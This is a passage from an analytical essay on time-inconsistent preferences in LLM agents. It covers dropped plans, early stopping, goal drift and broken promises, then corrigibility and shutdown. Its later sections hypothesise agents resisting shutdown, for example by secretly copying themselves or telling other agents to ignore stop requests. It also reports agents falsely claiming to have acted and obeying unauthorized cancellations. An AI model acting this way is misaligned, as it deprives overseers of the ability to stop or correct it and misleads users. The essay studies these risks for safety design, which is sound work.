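Another group could answer at step 0 and keep that answer in its transcript, which would show whether stating a plan helps the agent wait. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) found that prompting agents to commit to an approach made their later behaviour less variable than giving them a filler passage of the same length. Asking in advance could therefore change the later choice, so this group needs its own control that receives filler instead, to separate the effect of the commitment from that of the extra text.

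The experimenter has to repeat each version often enough to measure noise. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 50% requires about 90 runs per group. A fall from 70% to 60% requires about 350 per group, which is still far fewer than 84,540 runs.

Recording the probability of each answer would give more information than recording one answer per run. Okcu and colleagues did this when they interrupted the model's reasoning in the grid experiment. The preferred move almost always settled before the model wrote that it had decided, by a median of 523 tokens. The experiment should therefore measure both choices at the same point in the reasoning, such as after it has finished. Otherwise, a preference that forms during the reasoning could look like one that changes between steps.

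The larger reward must also be small enough to expose a reversal. A hyperbolic agent with *k* = 0.01 per step would choose to wait for 200 points both in advance and at step 20. If the larger reward were 118 points, the agent would plan to wait, because in advance it values the 118 points at 84.3 and the 100 points at 83.3. At step 20 it would take the 100 points, because it would then value the 118 at only 98.3.

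The experimenter can look for the smallest sum that makes the agent wait, rather than guess the right one. For this agent it is about 117 points at step 0 and 120 at step 20. Strack and Taubinsky propose a similar solution for people, which is to ask how much money, paid much later, each option is worth to them. If the value of that money doesn't change between the two times they are asked, the price a consistent person gives in advance should equal the average of the prices they give later. In the snack example, someone who would pay $1 for the healthy snack in advance, but only $0.20 on average when the time came, would be inconsistent.

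Finally, the experimenter can offer a binding choice at step 0 that removes the option of taking 100 points at step 20. An agent that foresees its own change of preference should accept, even for a small fee. A naive agent would see no need to bind itself, so refusal is not evidence of consistency. Acceptance is not conclusive either, because an agent that expects to sometimes pick the wrong option by accident also has reason to pay. The size of the fee it accepts can help distinguish these cases. If the agent loses an average of 2 points to random errors but will pay 10 to bind itself, it must expect something other than those errors to change its choice.

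## Plans dropped and promises broken in long tasks

An agent whose time-inconsistent preferences favoured the present would readily plan work that takes effort before it brings any benefit, such as testing its code, and then skip that work when the time came. It would still remember the plan, so a reminder would not help. Agents often drop plans in long tasks, but most of the evidence points to other causes, which need other remedies.

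### A lost plan

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) presents an agent that played these games for 200 to 400 actions at a time. A language model proposes the agent's goals and actions, while ordinary code records what the agent has learned and plans to do. The model consults the recorded plan when it chooses an action.

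When Arjmandi removed the stored plan and changed nothing else, the share of steps on which the agent abandoned its plan rose from 0% to 100%. The result comes from one game, with three runs of each version. Only two of the runs without the stored plan could be scored, because in the other the agent never produced the material from which the code builds plans.

Arjmandi scored the agent that had no plan against the plan the complete agent would have made, which the code worked out but did not show to the model. A step counted as abandonment if the agent neither took the planned action nor hit the planned target. The agent therefore scored 1 for failing to follow a plan it could not see. This shows how much it relied on the stored plan, but not what it would have preferred if it had seen the plan. The experiment also offered no smaller, sooner reward as an alternative to following the plan.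 Keeping the plan did not bring success either, since no version of the agent completed a level in any of 52 runs.

Showing the agent its plan again partway through the task would be more informative. If the agent then went back to the plan, it had simply lost track of it. A change of preference would be more plausible if the agent read the plan and still chose something quicker, run after run.

Psychologists call the ability to carry out an earlier intention at the right time prospective memory. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can keep an intention before it has reason to act on it, and can judge that it is time to act but still not do so. Only the second case could involve a change of preference.

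*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tested prospective memory over a simulated week of 80 steps. Agents had to choose everyday activities while carrying out 81 tasks, such as taking medication at 21:00 or booking an appointment once a slot opened. The best of eight setups let the agent switch on periodic reminders to check for new information. It scored 65.1% on a measure that penalises missed tasks and tasks done at the wrong time. Agents that kept a to-do list scored 62.8% and raised the fewest false alarms.

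Automatic reminders every 30 simulated minutes gave the best results on tasks that depended on hidden information, such as a new email, though agents still completed only 15.8% of those tasks. But the overall score fell to 57.8% because the agents also did many things that were not due. Present bias can't explain these extra actions, since it would make an agent put work off.

### Errors that build up

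An agent can also fail to carry out a plan it can still see. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and had to add it to a running total. The models did not have to plan, and most got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

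If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing *n* steps without error is pⁿ. That chance falls to one half at

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model that is 99% accurate at each step would have about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, while a model that is 99.9% accurate would have the same chance on a 693-step task. In a 200-step task, the first model would succeed 13% of the time and the second 82%.

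Accuracy in the experiment fell as the runs went on, and Sinha and colleagues found that the models' earlier mistakes were part of the reason. When they rewrote a model's earlier answers to include more mistakes, the model was less accurate at turn 100. Larger models were still vulnerable to this effect, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were not, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

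A wrong total takes as much work as a right one and arrives no sooner, so impatience doesn't explain the error, even though such an agent might seem to be losing interest as a person would.

The risk of errors can, however, give an agent a good reason to stop early. If each step has a 1% chance of ruining the result, a result 100 steps away has a 37% chance of surviving. An agent that knows this should take 1 point now over 2 points at the end, which are worth 0.73 on average. It would look impatient, but it would keep to its plans because the risk per step is constant. If it found part-way through that it was making more mistakes than expected, it might sensibly change its plan, but that would be a response to new information.

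### Misjudged time

Agents may also plan badly because they misjudge how long their work takes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate how long each of 68 short tasks would take them. The median estimate was 6.1 times the actual time for GPT-5 and 3.6 times for GPT-4o. Two small open models were closer on average, but their estimates had no significant relationship to the actual times. On six longer tasks that required tools, estimates were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10. GPT-4o's estimate afterwards was 30 seconds for tasks that had taken ten minutes.

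A large error in estimating time can look like a change in preferences. Suppose a coding agent has an hour for a task and plans to run its tests at the end. The tests take 5 minutes, but the agent expects them to take 30. With 20 minutes left, it concludes that there isn't time and skips them. Its preferences have not changed, and it would have kept to the plan if it had a record of how long the tests took last time.

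### Drifting from a goal

Goal drift is an agent's departure from the goal in its instructions. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models run a simulated investment fund for 30 steps. Their instructions were to maximise profit, but messages from stakeholders urged them to put the environment first. The oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted towards environmental investments, while the newer models kept almost perfectly to maximising profit.

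The researchers then had each newer model take over after 30 steps in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned first usually recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit.

Some models also stuck too firmly to an old goal. When the researchers changed the instructions from profit to low emissions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. Present bias would not cause this, but a tendency to continue whatever is already in the transcript could explain both this failure and the inherited drift.

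An agent that came to prefer environmental shares only because its transcript had filled with them would be time-inconsistent, but not present-biased. Menon and colleagues did not ask the agents in advance what they would choose, so they can't tell whether any agent's preference changed.

Part of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini returned fully to the goal only when the prompt stated that it had to use its whole budget, including money already invested. Most of the models also recovered better in a second task, prioritizing patients in an emergency department.

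*The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey of long-task agents, describes an experiment in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Every model had some runs that broke down, and these rarely recovered. The breakdowns had no clear link to how full the model's context was, so running out of memory can't fully explain them. The survey also identifies compaction as a danger, because replacing older parts of a transcript with a summary can silently erase some of their content.

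### Stopping early

Ending a task with most of the work undone looks more like impatience. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave five models 1,050 office and logistics tasks of different lengths. Of the failed runs that the agent itself ended, 2.4% on the shortest tasks and 54.0% on the longest stopped with less than a quarter of the goals met and more than half of the permitted tool calls unused.

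In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a final answer after completing 11 of 81 required pages and using 172 of its 1,715 permitted calls. When asked to confirm, it submitted another final answer without doing any more work. Compaction had not yet occurred, so compaction can't have erased the instructions.

An agent that steeply discounts future rewards would also give up more often on longer tasks, but it should do so at the start, as in the marshmallow task. GPT-5.6 Sol worked for 172 calls before it stopped, so discounting explains its run poorly. Discounting better explains Gemini 3.8 Flash's failed runs on the longest tasks, where it typically stopped with about 1% of the goals met and 96% of its calls unused. But an agent that expected to fail, or that thought delivering a first part of the work was enough, might do the same. Even real impatience would be time-inconsistent only if the agent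 had earlier preferred to finish.

The agent's software can greatly affect its success rate. On 50 of the finance tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 18% of the time in the main setup and 84% of the time in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex gave the model more direct access to the tools and also handled its context differently, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. A fixed dislike of long tasks would not easily explain such a large difference.

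Sometimes an agent stops because it can't work out what to do next. *BABA-Bench*, a 2026 test of agents that act on behalf of patients, recorded 1,053 incomplete runs, and 71% of them ended because the agent declared that it had finished. When the researchers gave the agents a verified route through each case, full success rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2% for Muse Spark 1.2. The earlier failures evidently came largely from not finding the right steps, rather than from refusing to carry them out.

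Other agents stop because they overestimate how much they have done, as *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) found on long command-line tasks. An agent may also mistake the end of one stage for the end of its turn. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Alibaba's qwen3.7-max wrote a hypothesis, said it was ready for its next instruction, and stopped after about a minute without running any experiments.

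Requiring evidence that the work is complete can prevent many early stops. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), agents resumed tasks from a point where some work was missing. They stopped too soon in 40 of 66 runs under an ordinary controller and in none with the evidence requirement. However, the requirement may make an agent keep working on a task that is already complete.

### Choosing a remedy

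These causes can all produce the same result, such as a program the agent never tested. The table lists evidence that would help tell them apart, and a remedy for each.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Lost plan | The agent resumes the plan when it sees it again | A stored list of unfinished tasks |
| Accumulated errors | Accuracy recovers when someone corrects the earlier mistakes in the transcript | Reasoning before each step, and removing wrong results from the transcript |
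| Misjudged time | The choice changes once the agent has a clock and past running times | A clock and a log of running times |
| Drift towards the transcript | A fresh agent with the same instructions chooses differently | Explicit instructions, and a check of the transcript before another agent takes over |
| False belief that the work is done | The agent reports unfinished work as complete | Evidence of completion before it can stop |
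| Changed preference | The agent knows the plan and what remains, but repeatedly chooses the quicker option | A commitment device |

A useful task list records more than the goal. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) describes a list that stores each intention with the condition that should trigger it, the action to take, and whether it is pending, done or cancelled. Ordinary code updates the list, and the language model only has to interpret the situation.

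When it is unclear why an agent drops its plans, a second agent could supervise it while it works. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a check at the end may come after the agent has wasted a lot of work. But a supervisor may struggle to detect drift as it happens, because each action can look reasonable on its own.

These studies show that a dropped plan is weak evidence of a changed preference. They don't rule out such a change, because none of them tested for the pattern in the last row of the table.

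### Plans that fail with fixed preferences

Economists also use "time inconsistency" for a problem that can arise even when nobody's preferences change. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described it in 1977 in *Rules Rather than Discretion*. One of their examples is a government that does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. If people believe the announcement, they build elsewhere. But once there are houses on the plain, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so the government pays. People who foresee this build on the plain anyway.

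Suppose the government's costs are 0 if nobody builds on the flood plain, 10 if it protects the houses, and 30 if it leaves them to flood. It ranks these outcomes the same way throughout. Before anyone builds, the best policy is to refuse to pay for protection, because the refusal could influence where people build. Once the houses are built, refusing can no longer have that effect, and protecting them costs less than letting them flood.

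A language model agent could face the same problem when it negotiates. For example, an agent buying an item worth $120 to its user might announce that it will refuse any price above $100. If the seller then offers the item at $110, the agent accepts, because its user gains $10 from the deal and nothing from a refusal. The transcript now contains a plan to refuse $110 followed by a decision to pay it. This looks like a preference reversal, but an agent that did not discount the future at all would do the same.

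The announcement was an attempt to influence the seller. An experimenter could distinguish this from present bias by asking the agent privately, before the negotiation, which offers it would actually accept. Any price below $120 would be worth accepting, and an agent with fixed preferences should give that answer both before and during the negotiation.

### Broken promises in one-shot games

Announcements and preferences can also differ in experiments on promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games with three to five players. Each model was told what it and the other players had publicly promised to do, then privately chose an action. On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6% of scenarios, in most cases without acknowledging it in their reasoning.

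Shi and colleagues assigned these promises rather than having the models make them, so that every model would face the same choices. This makes the models easier to compare, but it leaves no record of what a model preferred beforehand.

Even if the model had made its promise freely, breaking it would not have shown a change of preference. In the public goods game, each player earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. A selfish player might promise five tokens to encourage the others while intending all along to give none, in which case its preference never changes. Because each game has only one round, the results also can't show whether a preference changes as a reward gets closer.

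The 56.6% figure also doesn't estimate how often agents break promises in practice, because the researchers covered every possible combination of promises, including foolish ones. In one game, everyone suffers a large loss if nobody volunteers. If all the players have promised not to volunteer, a model that breaks its promise helps everyone, including itself. The study records such cases separately as "win-win" but still counts them towards the total.

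### Promises an agent cannot keep, and who can cancel them

An agent can also make a promise it cannot keep even when it makes it. A chatbot that says it will remind someone tomorrow may have no way of running again until that person writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and other later actions. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open models made impossible promises or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9% of replies. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4.4%, although it also judged the replies.

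Even with a suitable tool, every model sometimes promised a reminder without scheduling one. A later change of preference isn't needed to explain these failures, because the agent did nothing to keep the promise when it made it. A user who never gets the reminder might still conclude that the agent changed its mind or forgot.

Telling the open models when they could run almost halved their failures in cases where they had no way to act. It made no difference when a scheduling tool was available, because they failed there by not using the tool. Explicitly instructing the models to use the right tool or decline prevented most failures, but made them refuse more requests they could have fulfilled than any other method did. Checking each reply and rewriting the faulty ones worked better and caused fewer unnecessary refusals.

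Sometimes an agent should break a promise because the person it made the promise to no longer wants it kept. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen et al., 2026) studied this in a simulated workplace chat. An agent promised an employee that it would do something later, such as book a room once a meeting's agenda was final. In some versions the employee cancelled the request, and in others a colleague, a manager or a bot tried to cancel it.

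The version in which nobody cancelled is the closest of these experiments to a follow-up test, because nothing relevant changed between the promise and the moment to act. Llama 3.1 8B still failed to keep its promise 64% of the time, GPT-6 Luna 36% and GPT-6.1 Sol 17%. Wei and colleagues treat these failures as forgetting. Some models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, failed partly because one type of request asked for an announcement without supplying its text, and they asked for the text instead of posting anything.

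The small Qwen3.5-9B often made the opposite mistake. After the employee cancelled directly, it did the task anyway in 69% of runs, often after acknowledging the cancellation. It had apparently lost track of the promise's status, since a model trying to avoid work would be unlikely to do a cancelled task. Larger models tended to accept cancellations from the wrong person. Without a policy on who could cancel, GPT-6.1 Sol dropped the promise in 83% of runs after an unauthorized colleague told it to.

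These two errors need different remedies. Four of the five models tested stopped carrying out cancelled promises when they kept their own list of promises. A paragraph explaining who could cancel a promise helped the larger models ignore cancellations from people without authority. GPT-6 Luna's accuracy was 49% with that paragraph alone and 83% with the list added.

### What commitment devices offer

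A commitment device helps if an agent would otherwise abandon a plan that it still remembers and understands. Suppose testing a program requires 3 points of effort at step 20 and brings 5 points of benefit at step 40. The agent has a present bias of β = 0.5 and no other discounting. At step 0, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the agent gives each half weight. It values testing at 0.5 × (5 − 3), or 1 point, and plans to do it. At step 20, the effort is immediate and only the benefit gets half weight. Testing is then worth 2.5 − 3, or −0.5 points, so the agent skips it.

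The example now includes a 10% chance that the agent will learn just before step 20 that the tests have become pointless. The table compares three interventions. The first reminds the agent of its plan, the second forces it to test, and the third deducts 1 point if it tries to finish without testing. The values are average points before discounting.

| Agent | No help | Reminder | Compulsory test | 1-point charge |
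|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, remembers its plan | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Consistent, loses its plan | 0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Present-biased, remembers its plan | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

A reminder is best for the forgetful agent because it leaves the agent free to skip pointless tests. A reminder doesn't help the present-biased agent, but a compulsory test does. The compulsory test wastes 3 points whenever testing is pointless, so for this agent it would do more harm than good if the chance of that rose above 40%. An agent that is already consistent and remembers its plan gains nothing from a compulsory test and still loses points when testing is pointless.

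The 1-point penalty for skipping the tests is better than forcing the agent to run them, because the present-biased agent will accept the penalty only when circumstances have really changed. When the tests are useful, running them feels like a loss of only 0.5 points, so the agent runs them. When they are pointless, it would lose 3 points by running them, so it skips them and accepts the penalty. A language model may not care about points, but a developer could create a similar small obstacle by making the agent justify skipping the tests or get a person's approval.

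Whether the agent would choose such a device depends on its foresight. At step 0, a sophisticated agent would give up as much as 0.75 points immediately for the compulsory test, because it knows that it would otherwise skip useful tests. A naive agent expects to earn 1.8 points without help, so it would refuse the compulsory test even if accepting it required giving up no points. Its developer would have to impose the test. Showing the agent how often it skipped tests in earlier runs might also make it more sophisticated.

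Having an agent state its plan is a milder form of commitment, but it may not improve the agent's results. The commitment prompts in *When Agents Commit Too Soon* made agents less variable, with no evidence that they became more accurate. If an agent commits early to a wrong approach, the commitment may only make its errors more consistent.

The negotiating agent needs a different kind of commitment device, because the seller has to believe its refusal. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that commitment has strategic value only if it is credible. In principle, two programs could check each other's commitments by reading each other's code before they deal. This fails if the code is too complex to inspect fully, or if someone can change it afterwards.

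Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* connecting agents to arrangements that people already use, such as contracts and escrow, in which a third party holds money until both sides have done what they agreed. If an agent would gain $3 by breaking a promise but lose a $4 deposit, it does better to keep the promise. Smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, could enforce this without a court. But they need a reliable digital source for the facts, which is often missing when an agreement concerns something physical, such as the condition of a building.

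Chan and colleagues also warn that an agent may misunderstand its user and commit money to a project that the user does not support. There should therefore be a way to cancel a commitment when circumstances change or the agent was wrong. An agent that can cancel its own commitments can do so whenever its preferences change, so someone else should usually hold that power, especially when a commitment could affect whether people can shut the agent down.

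## Accepting correction and shutdown

People who run an agent may need to stop it or change its instructions partway through a task. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system "corrigible" if it goes along with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though rational agents have incentives to resist by default. Time inconsistency complicates correction because an agent may accept a correction in advance and object to it when it comes, or the other way round.

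### The shutdown problem

Some systems can't resist shutdown. Thornley (2024) notes in *The Shutdown Problem* that MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has no information that people can switch it off and no way to stop them. A more capable agent with internet access might disable its off switch, copy itself to another server or talk its operators out of stopping it. Most goals would give it a reason to do so, even without a fear of death, because an agent that has shut down can't pursue them.

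Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. A corrigible agent must also let people modify it, repair a broken button, and pass this behaviour on to any new agents it creates. Soares and colleagues examined several designs and concluded that none had yet been shown to meet all the requirements.

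An agent that cares about results will usually care whether it keeps running. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers up to five facts, either in a short run that ends in an early shutdown or in a long one. Each length has six possible results, which makes 36 pairs of a short run and a long run. To be useful, the agent must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. Suppose it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long one. If its preferences are transitive, it must prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one. If its preferences are also complete, meaning that it either ranks any two outcomes or values them exactly equally, it can be indifferent in at most six of the 36 pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about whether someone presses the shutdown button. Thornley proves that, under some further assumptions, the agent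 will act on that preference.

### Why patience makes resistance more likely

Resisting shutdown takes time and resources, but Thornley proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence whether it shuts down.

Suppose the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at step 2 than 50 at step 1, which Thornley considers a low standard of patience for a useful agent. It learns that someone will shut it down at step 2 unless it spends all of step 1 preventing this. If it does nothing, it finds 50 facts at step 1 and then stops. It prefers to find none at step 1 and 101 at step 2, so it gives up the 50 facts to stay on. The theorem also implies that an agent that prefers to be off will accept a loss to make someone press the button.

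How much an agent would sacrifice to avoid shutdown depends on its discount function. Suppose an agent earns 1 point at each of the next 100 steps if it avoids shutdown, and nothing otherwise. The table shows the most points it would give up immediately to stay on.

| Discounting | Largest immediate sacrifice |
|---|---|
| None | 100 points |
| Exponential, 1% per step | 62.9 points |
| β–δ, β = 0.6, δ = 1 | 60 points |
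| Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 per step | 35.4 points |
| Exponential, 5% per step | 19.4 points |

The last two agents start with the same discount rate, but the hyperbolic one would give up nearly twice as much because its rate falls with delay.

Developers could try to make an agent impatient by rewarding later results less during training. Thornley calls this promising but warns that it makes the agent less useful. In the table, the agent that discounts at 5% per step wouldn't give up 20 points to avoid shutdown, but it also wouldn't give up 20 points to test a program if the tests brought 1 point at each of the next 100 steps. Impatience is a safeguard only if resisting always requires more points than the agent is willing to give up, so it could fail if the agent finds a way to resist that requires fewer.

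The theorem applies only to agents with complete, transitive preferences. Many of the language models described earlier did not respond sensibly even to simple changes in amounts and delays, so we can infer little about them from the theorem. The largest models in *Utility Engineering* came closer to meeting its conditions, since they had few cyclic preferences, though only in answers to hypothetical questions. Thornley was exploring whether developers could train agents to have incomplete preferences. Such an agent might have no preference between a short run and a long one, even if the long one became slightly better, but would still prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length.

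Present bias makes the amount an agent will give up depend on when it decides. The agent with β = 0.6 would give up at most 60 points immediately to gain 100 later. When both the loss and the gain are in the future, it weights them equally and plans to give up as many as 100. So if resisting means giving up 80 points to gain 100 later, the agent will plan to resist but give in when the time comes.

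### Agreeing to stop, then carrying on

Suppose an agent is correcting a company's customer records, and its operators plan to stop it at step 50 to fix an error in its instructions. The agent cares about the accuracy of the records. Stopping for the fix brings 10 points a little later, while continuing the current batch brings 7 points immediately. The agent has a present bias of β = 0.6 and no other discounting.

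At step 0, both results are in the future. The agent values stopping at 0.6 × 10, or 6, and carrying on at 0.6 × 7, or 4.2, so it agrees to stop. At step 50, the 7 points are immediate and get full weight, but stopping is still worth only 6, so the agent now prefers to carry on.

The agent's advance agreement to stop therefore doesn't settle what it will do, even if the agreement was sincere. A naive agent, which doesn't foresee its change of preference, would expect to stop, so a developer who checked its reasoning at step 0 for signs of deception would find none. An agent that had always intended to carry on could also agree to stop, but it would be lying, and the developer would need a different remedy.

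This reversal occurs if β is less than the immediate reward divided by the later one, which is 0.7 here. An agent with a β of 0.9, roughly the estimate for people doing tedious work, would stop as agreed. It would break the agreement only if continuing earned it more than 9 points.

The operators could use the earlier preference by having the agent authorise a stop it can't cancel. With β–δ discounting, asking one step ahead is enough, because both results are still in the future. A hyperbolic agent needs more notice. With k = 0.1 per step and a ten-step gap between the two rewards, it prefers to stop only if the decision is more than about 13 steps away. If the operators first ask at step 40 about a stop at step 50, it will already prefer to carry on.

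### Planning to carry on, then stopping

If the rewards are swapped, stopping at step 50 brings 7 points immediately, perhaps because the agent gets credit for handing over its finished work, and carrying on brings 10 points a little later. At step 0, the agent prefers to carry on, which it values at 6 points, compared with 4.2 for stopping. By step 50 it prefers to stop, because stopping is now worth 7 points to it and carrying on is still worth 6.

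If the agent is naive, its operators may never notice the conflict, because it plans to carry on, does nothing to secure that plan, and stops when they ask. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will give in, so it has a reason to block the stop in advance, while it still wants to carry on. At step 0, it would give up as much as 1.8 points (6 − 4.2) to do so. For example, it might start a copy of itself that its operators don't know about, or hand the remaining work to another agent with instructions to ignore requests to stop.

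The table compares these agents with a consistent one that doesn't discount at all.

| Agent | Stopping brings 10 later, carrying on 7 at once | Stopping brings 7 at once, carrying on 10 later |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Agrees to stop and does | Wants to carry on throughout |
| Present-biased and naive | Agrees to stop, then wants to carry on | Plans to carry on, then accepts the stop |
| Present-biased and sophisticated | Would pay up to 1.8 points to make sure it stops | Would pay up to 1.8 points to make sure it carries on |

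Time inconsistency can therefore help or harm corrigibility, depending mainly on which option brings its reward sooner. Present bias makes an agent more likely to accept correction or shutdown when stopping has the quicker reward or resisting has an immediate downside, and less likely when the benefits of a correction come later than those of carrying on. Foresight strengthens whichever preference the agent has in advance, provided the agent has some way to act on that preference.

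If the agent gains nothing by stopping and loses nothing by resisting, present bias makes no difference to whether it resists. With any β above zero, the agent prefers even a distant reward to none, both in advance and when it is told to stop. This may be the most common case for an agent rewarded only for finished tasks.

The two cases also call for opposite approaches to giving notice. An agent that will later be tempted to carry on can use early notice to commit to stopping, but one that will later be tempted to stop can use it to prevent the shutdown. Operators will rarely know which case they face, so relying on a well-timed request is risky. A stop mechanism that the agent can't access avoids the problem in both cases.

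### Would an inconsistent agent make itself consistent?

A sophisticated agent could go further than binding itself to one choice, and change how it makes all its later decisions. It would want those decisions to use the same relative weights that it now gives to all future steps, as Lattimore and Hutter's condition for consistency requires. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) keeps relative weights constant by assigning one weight to each step of an agent's life.

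The agent with β = 0.6 and no other discounting gives step 0 a weight of 1 and every later step a weight of 0.6. If it fixes those weights at step 0, every step from step 1 onwards counts equally, so it stops discounting. It would then be willing to give up 100 points, rather than 60, to avoid the shutdown in the earlier table.

A hyperbolic agent would also become more patient. Suppose its *k* is 0.05 per step and it fixes its weights at step 0. By step 50, it discounts as if *k* were 0.05/(1 + 0.05 × 50), or about 0.014 per step. The most it would give up to avoid the same shutdown rises from 35 points to about 62. Becoming consistent would make both agents better at carrying out long plans, but it would also give them a stronger reason to protect those plans from interruption.

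Whether an agent would want this change depends on how it evaluates changes to itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) considers agents that can rewrite their own goals or decision rules. What the paper calls a hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever goals it will have then. Such an agent would adopt a goal that gives every possible future the highest score. It would have no particular reason to fix its discounting, since it could make itself satisfied with any outcome.

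The "ignorant" agents in the same work do not account for how modifying themselves would affect their later actions. They may modify themselves at any step, because doing so seems to make no difference. Similarly, a naive present-biased agent already expects to follow its current plan, so it sees nothing to gain from making itself consistent.

An agent that foresees its later actions and judges them by its present goals will usually want to keep those goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that the agent it models will not choose to change its utility function or its temporal discounting. It also cites Jürgen Schmidhuber's result that a self-rewriting program called a Gödel machine changes its utility function only if it can first prove that the change is useful according to its present one.

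If an agent discounts consistently, changing its discount function would only make its decisions worse by its current standards. But a sophisticated present-biased agent expects to use different weights later and knows they will make it abandon its plan. Replacing those later weights therefore passes a test like Schmidhuber's, because the agent gets an outcome it now values at 6 rather than one it values at 4.2.

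There are three reasons to doubt that this would happen in practice. The gain may be small, since Lattimore and Hutter's limit on how much an agent loses by changing plans implies that an agent whose weights barely change has little to gain over a short run. An agent may also prefer to bind itself to one important choice rather than rewrite its whole decision procedure, which could introduce other errors. Finally, a sophisticated agent can leave its inconsistency in place and choose the best plan that it expects to follow.

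Present bias could make the agent put off the rewrite that would remove the bias. Suppose the rewrite takes 3 points of effort immediately and brings 4 points later, and the agent multiplies all future points by 0.6. Doing it now is worth 0.6 × 4 − 3, or −0.6, but doing it at the next step is worth 0.6 × (4 − 3), or 0.6. A naive agent that cared about the effort would plan to do it at the next step, and might delay forever.

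Most language model agents also can't edit their own weights (the numbers a model learns in training). They can write notes for later steps, change their instructions if they have access to them, or give instructions to other agents. An agent might change its behaviour by writing itself a note to value later results as much as immediate ones, but some models didn't follow similar instructions about patience in the experiments described earlier.

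Developers are more likely to remove the inconsistency, whatever the agent would choose. They want agents that finish long tasks, and training that rewards finished work would favour agents that keep to their plans. This could make an agent more likely to accept a correction it had agreed to in advance, but also more likely to carry out a plan to resist shutdown.

Soares and colleagues require a corrigible agent to keep its shutdown behaviour when it modifies itself. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes one approach, in which a switch changes the agent's goal and the agent wants to keep the switch working without wanting to press or block it. An agent that accepts shutdown only because stopping brings an immediate reward has no such protection, and it loses its reason to accept shutdown once it becomes patient.

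### Testing whether models accept changes to their values

Mazeika and colleagues tested a different part of corrigibility, whether models object to having their values changed in the future. They first used a model's choices to estimate how much it valued a wide range of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then described futures in which the model's preference between two of these outcomes had reversed.

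The severity of a reversal was the difference between the values the model currently assigned to the two outcomes, so reversing a strong preference was more severe than reversing a weak one. The researchers measured the value the model assigned to each reversal by asking it to compare the reversals with the other outcomes. The corrigibility score was the correlation between severity and this value. A lower score meant that the model assigned less value to severe reversals than to mild ones.

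Larger models scored lower, meaning they were less willing to accept big changes to their values. Mazeika and colleagues consider this worrying but note that it doesn't show that models actively resist such changes.

Part of the trend could come from better measurement. Larger models make more coherent choices, and noise pulls a correlation towards zero. Suppose two models have the same true correlation of −0.6. If half the variation in each measure is noise for the smaller model, its measured correlation will be about −0.3. If only a tenth is noise for the larger model, its measured correlation will be about −0.54. The larger model would look much less corrigible even though the two had the same attitude.

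A low score can also reflect good values. If a model strongly prefers peace to war, it should object to a future in which it prefers war. Developers would want it to accept legitimate corrections, but not to welcome every change. A better test would therefore state who was making the change and why. It would also report how much the model disliked the reversals overall, because the score is a correlation and would be zero for a model that strongly disliked every reversal equally.

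The score also doesn't show whether a model's preference about correction changes as the correction approaches. As in a one-sitting test, the model answers questions about a hypothetical future, and no one actually tries to change it. The models tested are more than a year old, so the trend may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

A follow-up test could use the copied, scripted runs proposed earlier. The experimenter would tell an agent at step 0 that an overseer may ask it to stop at step 50, then compare a copy's immediate answer with what the original does when the request comes. The experimenter could also give the agent an early chance to disable the stop, in a closed environment where this would do no harm. An agent that often took that chance, but otherwise accepted the stop at step 50, would look safe in a test that included only the final request.

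### Requiring acceptance whatever the agent prefers

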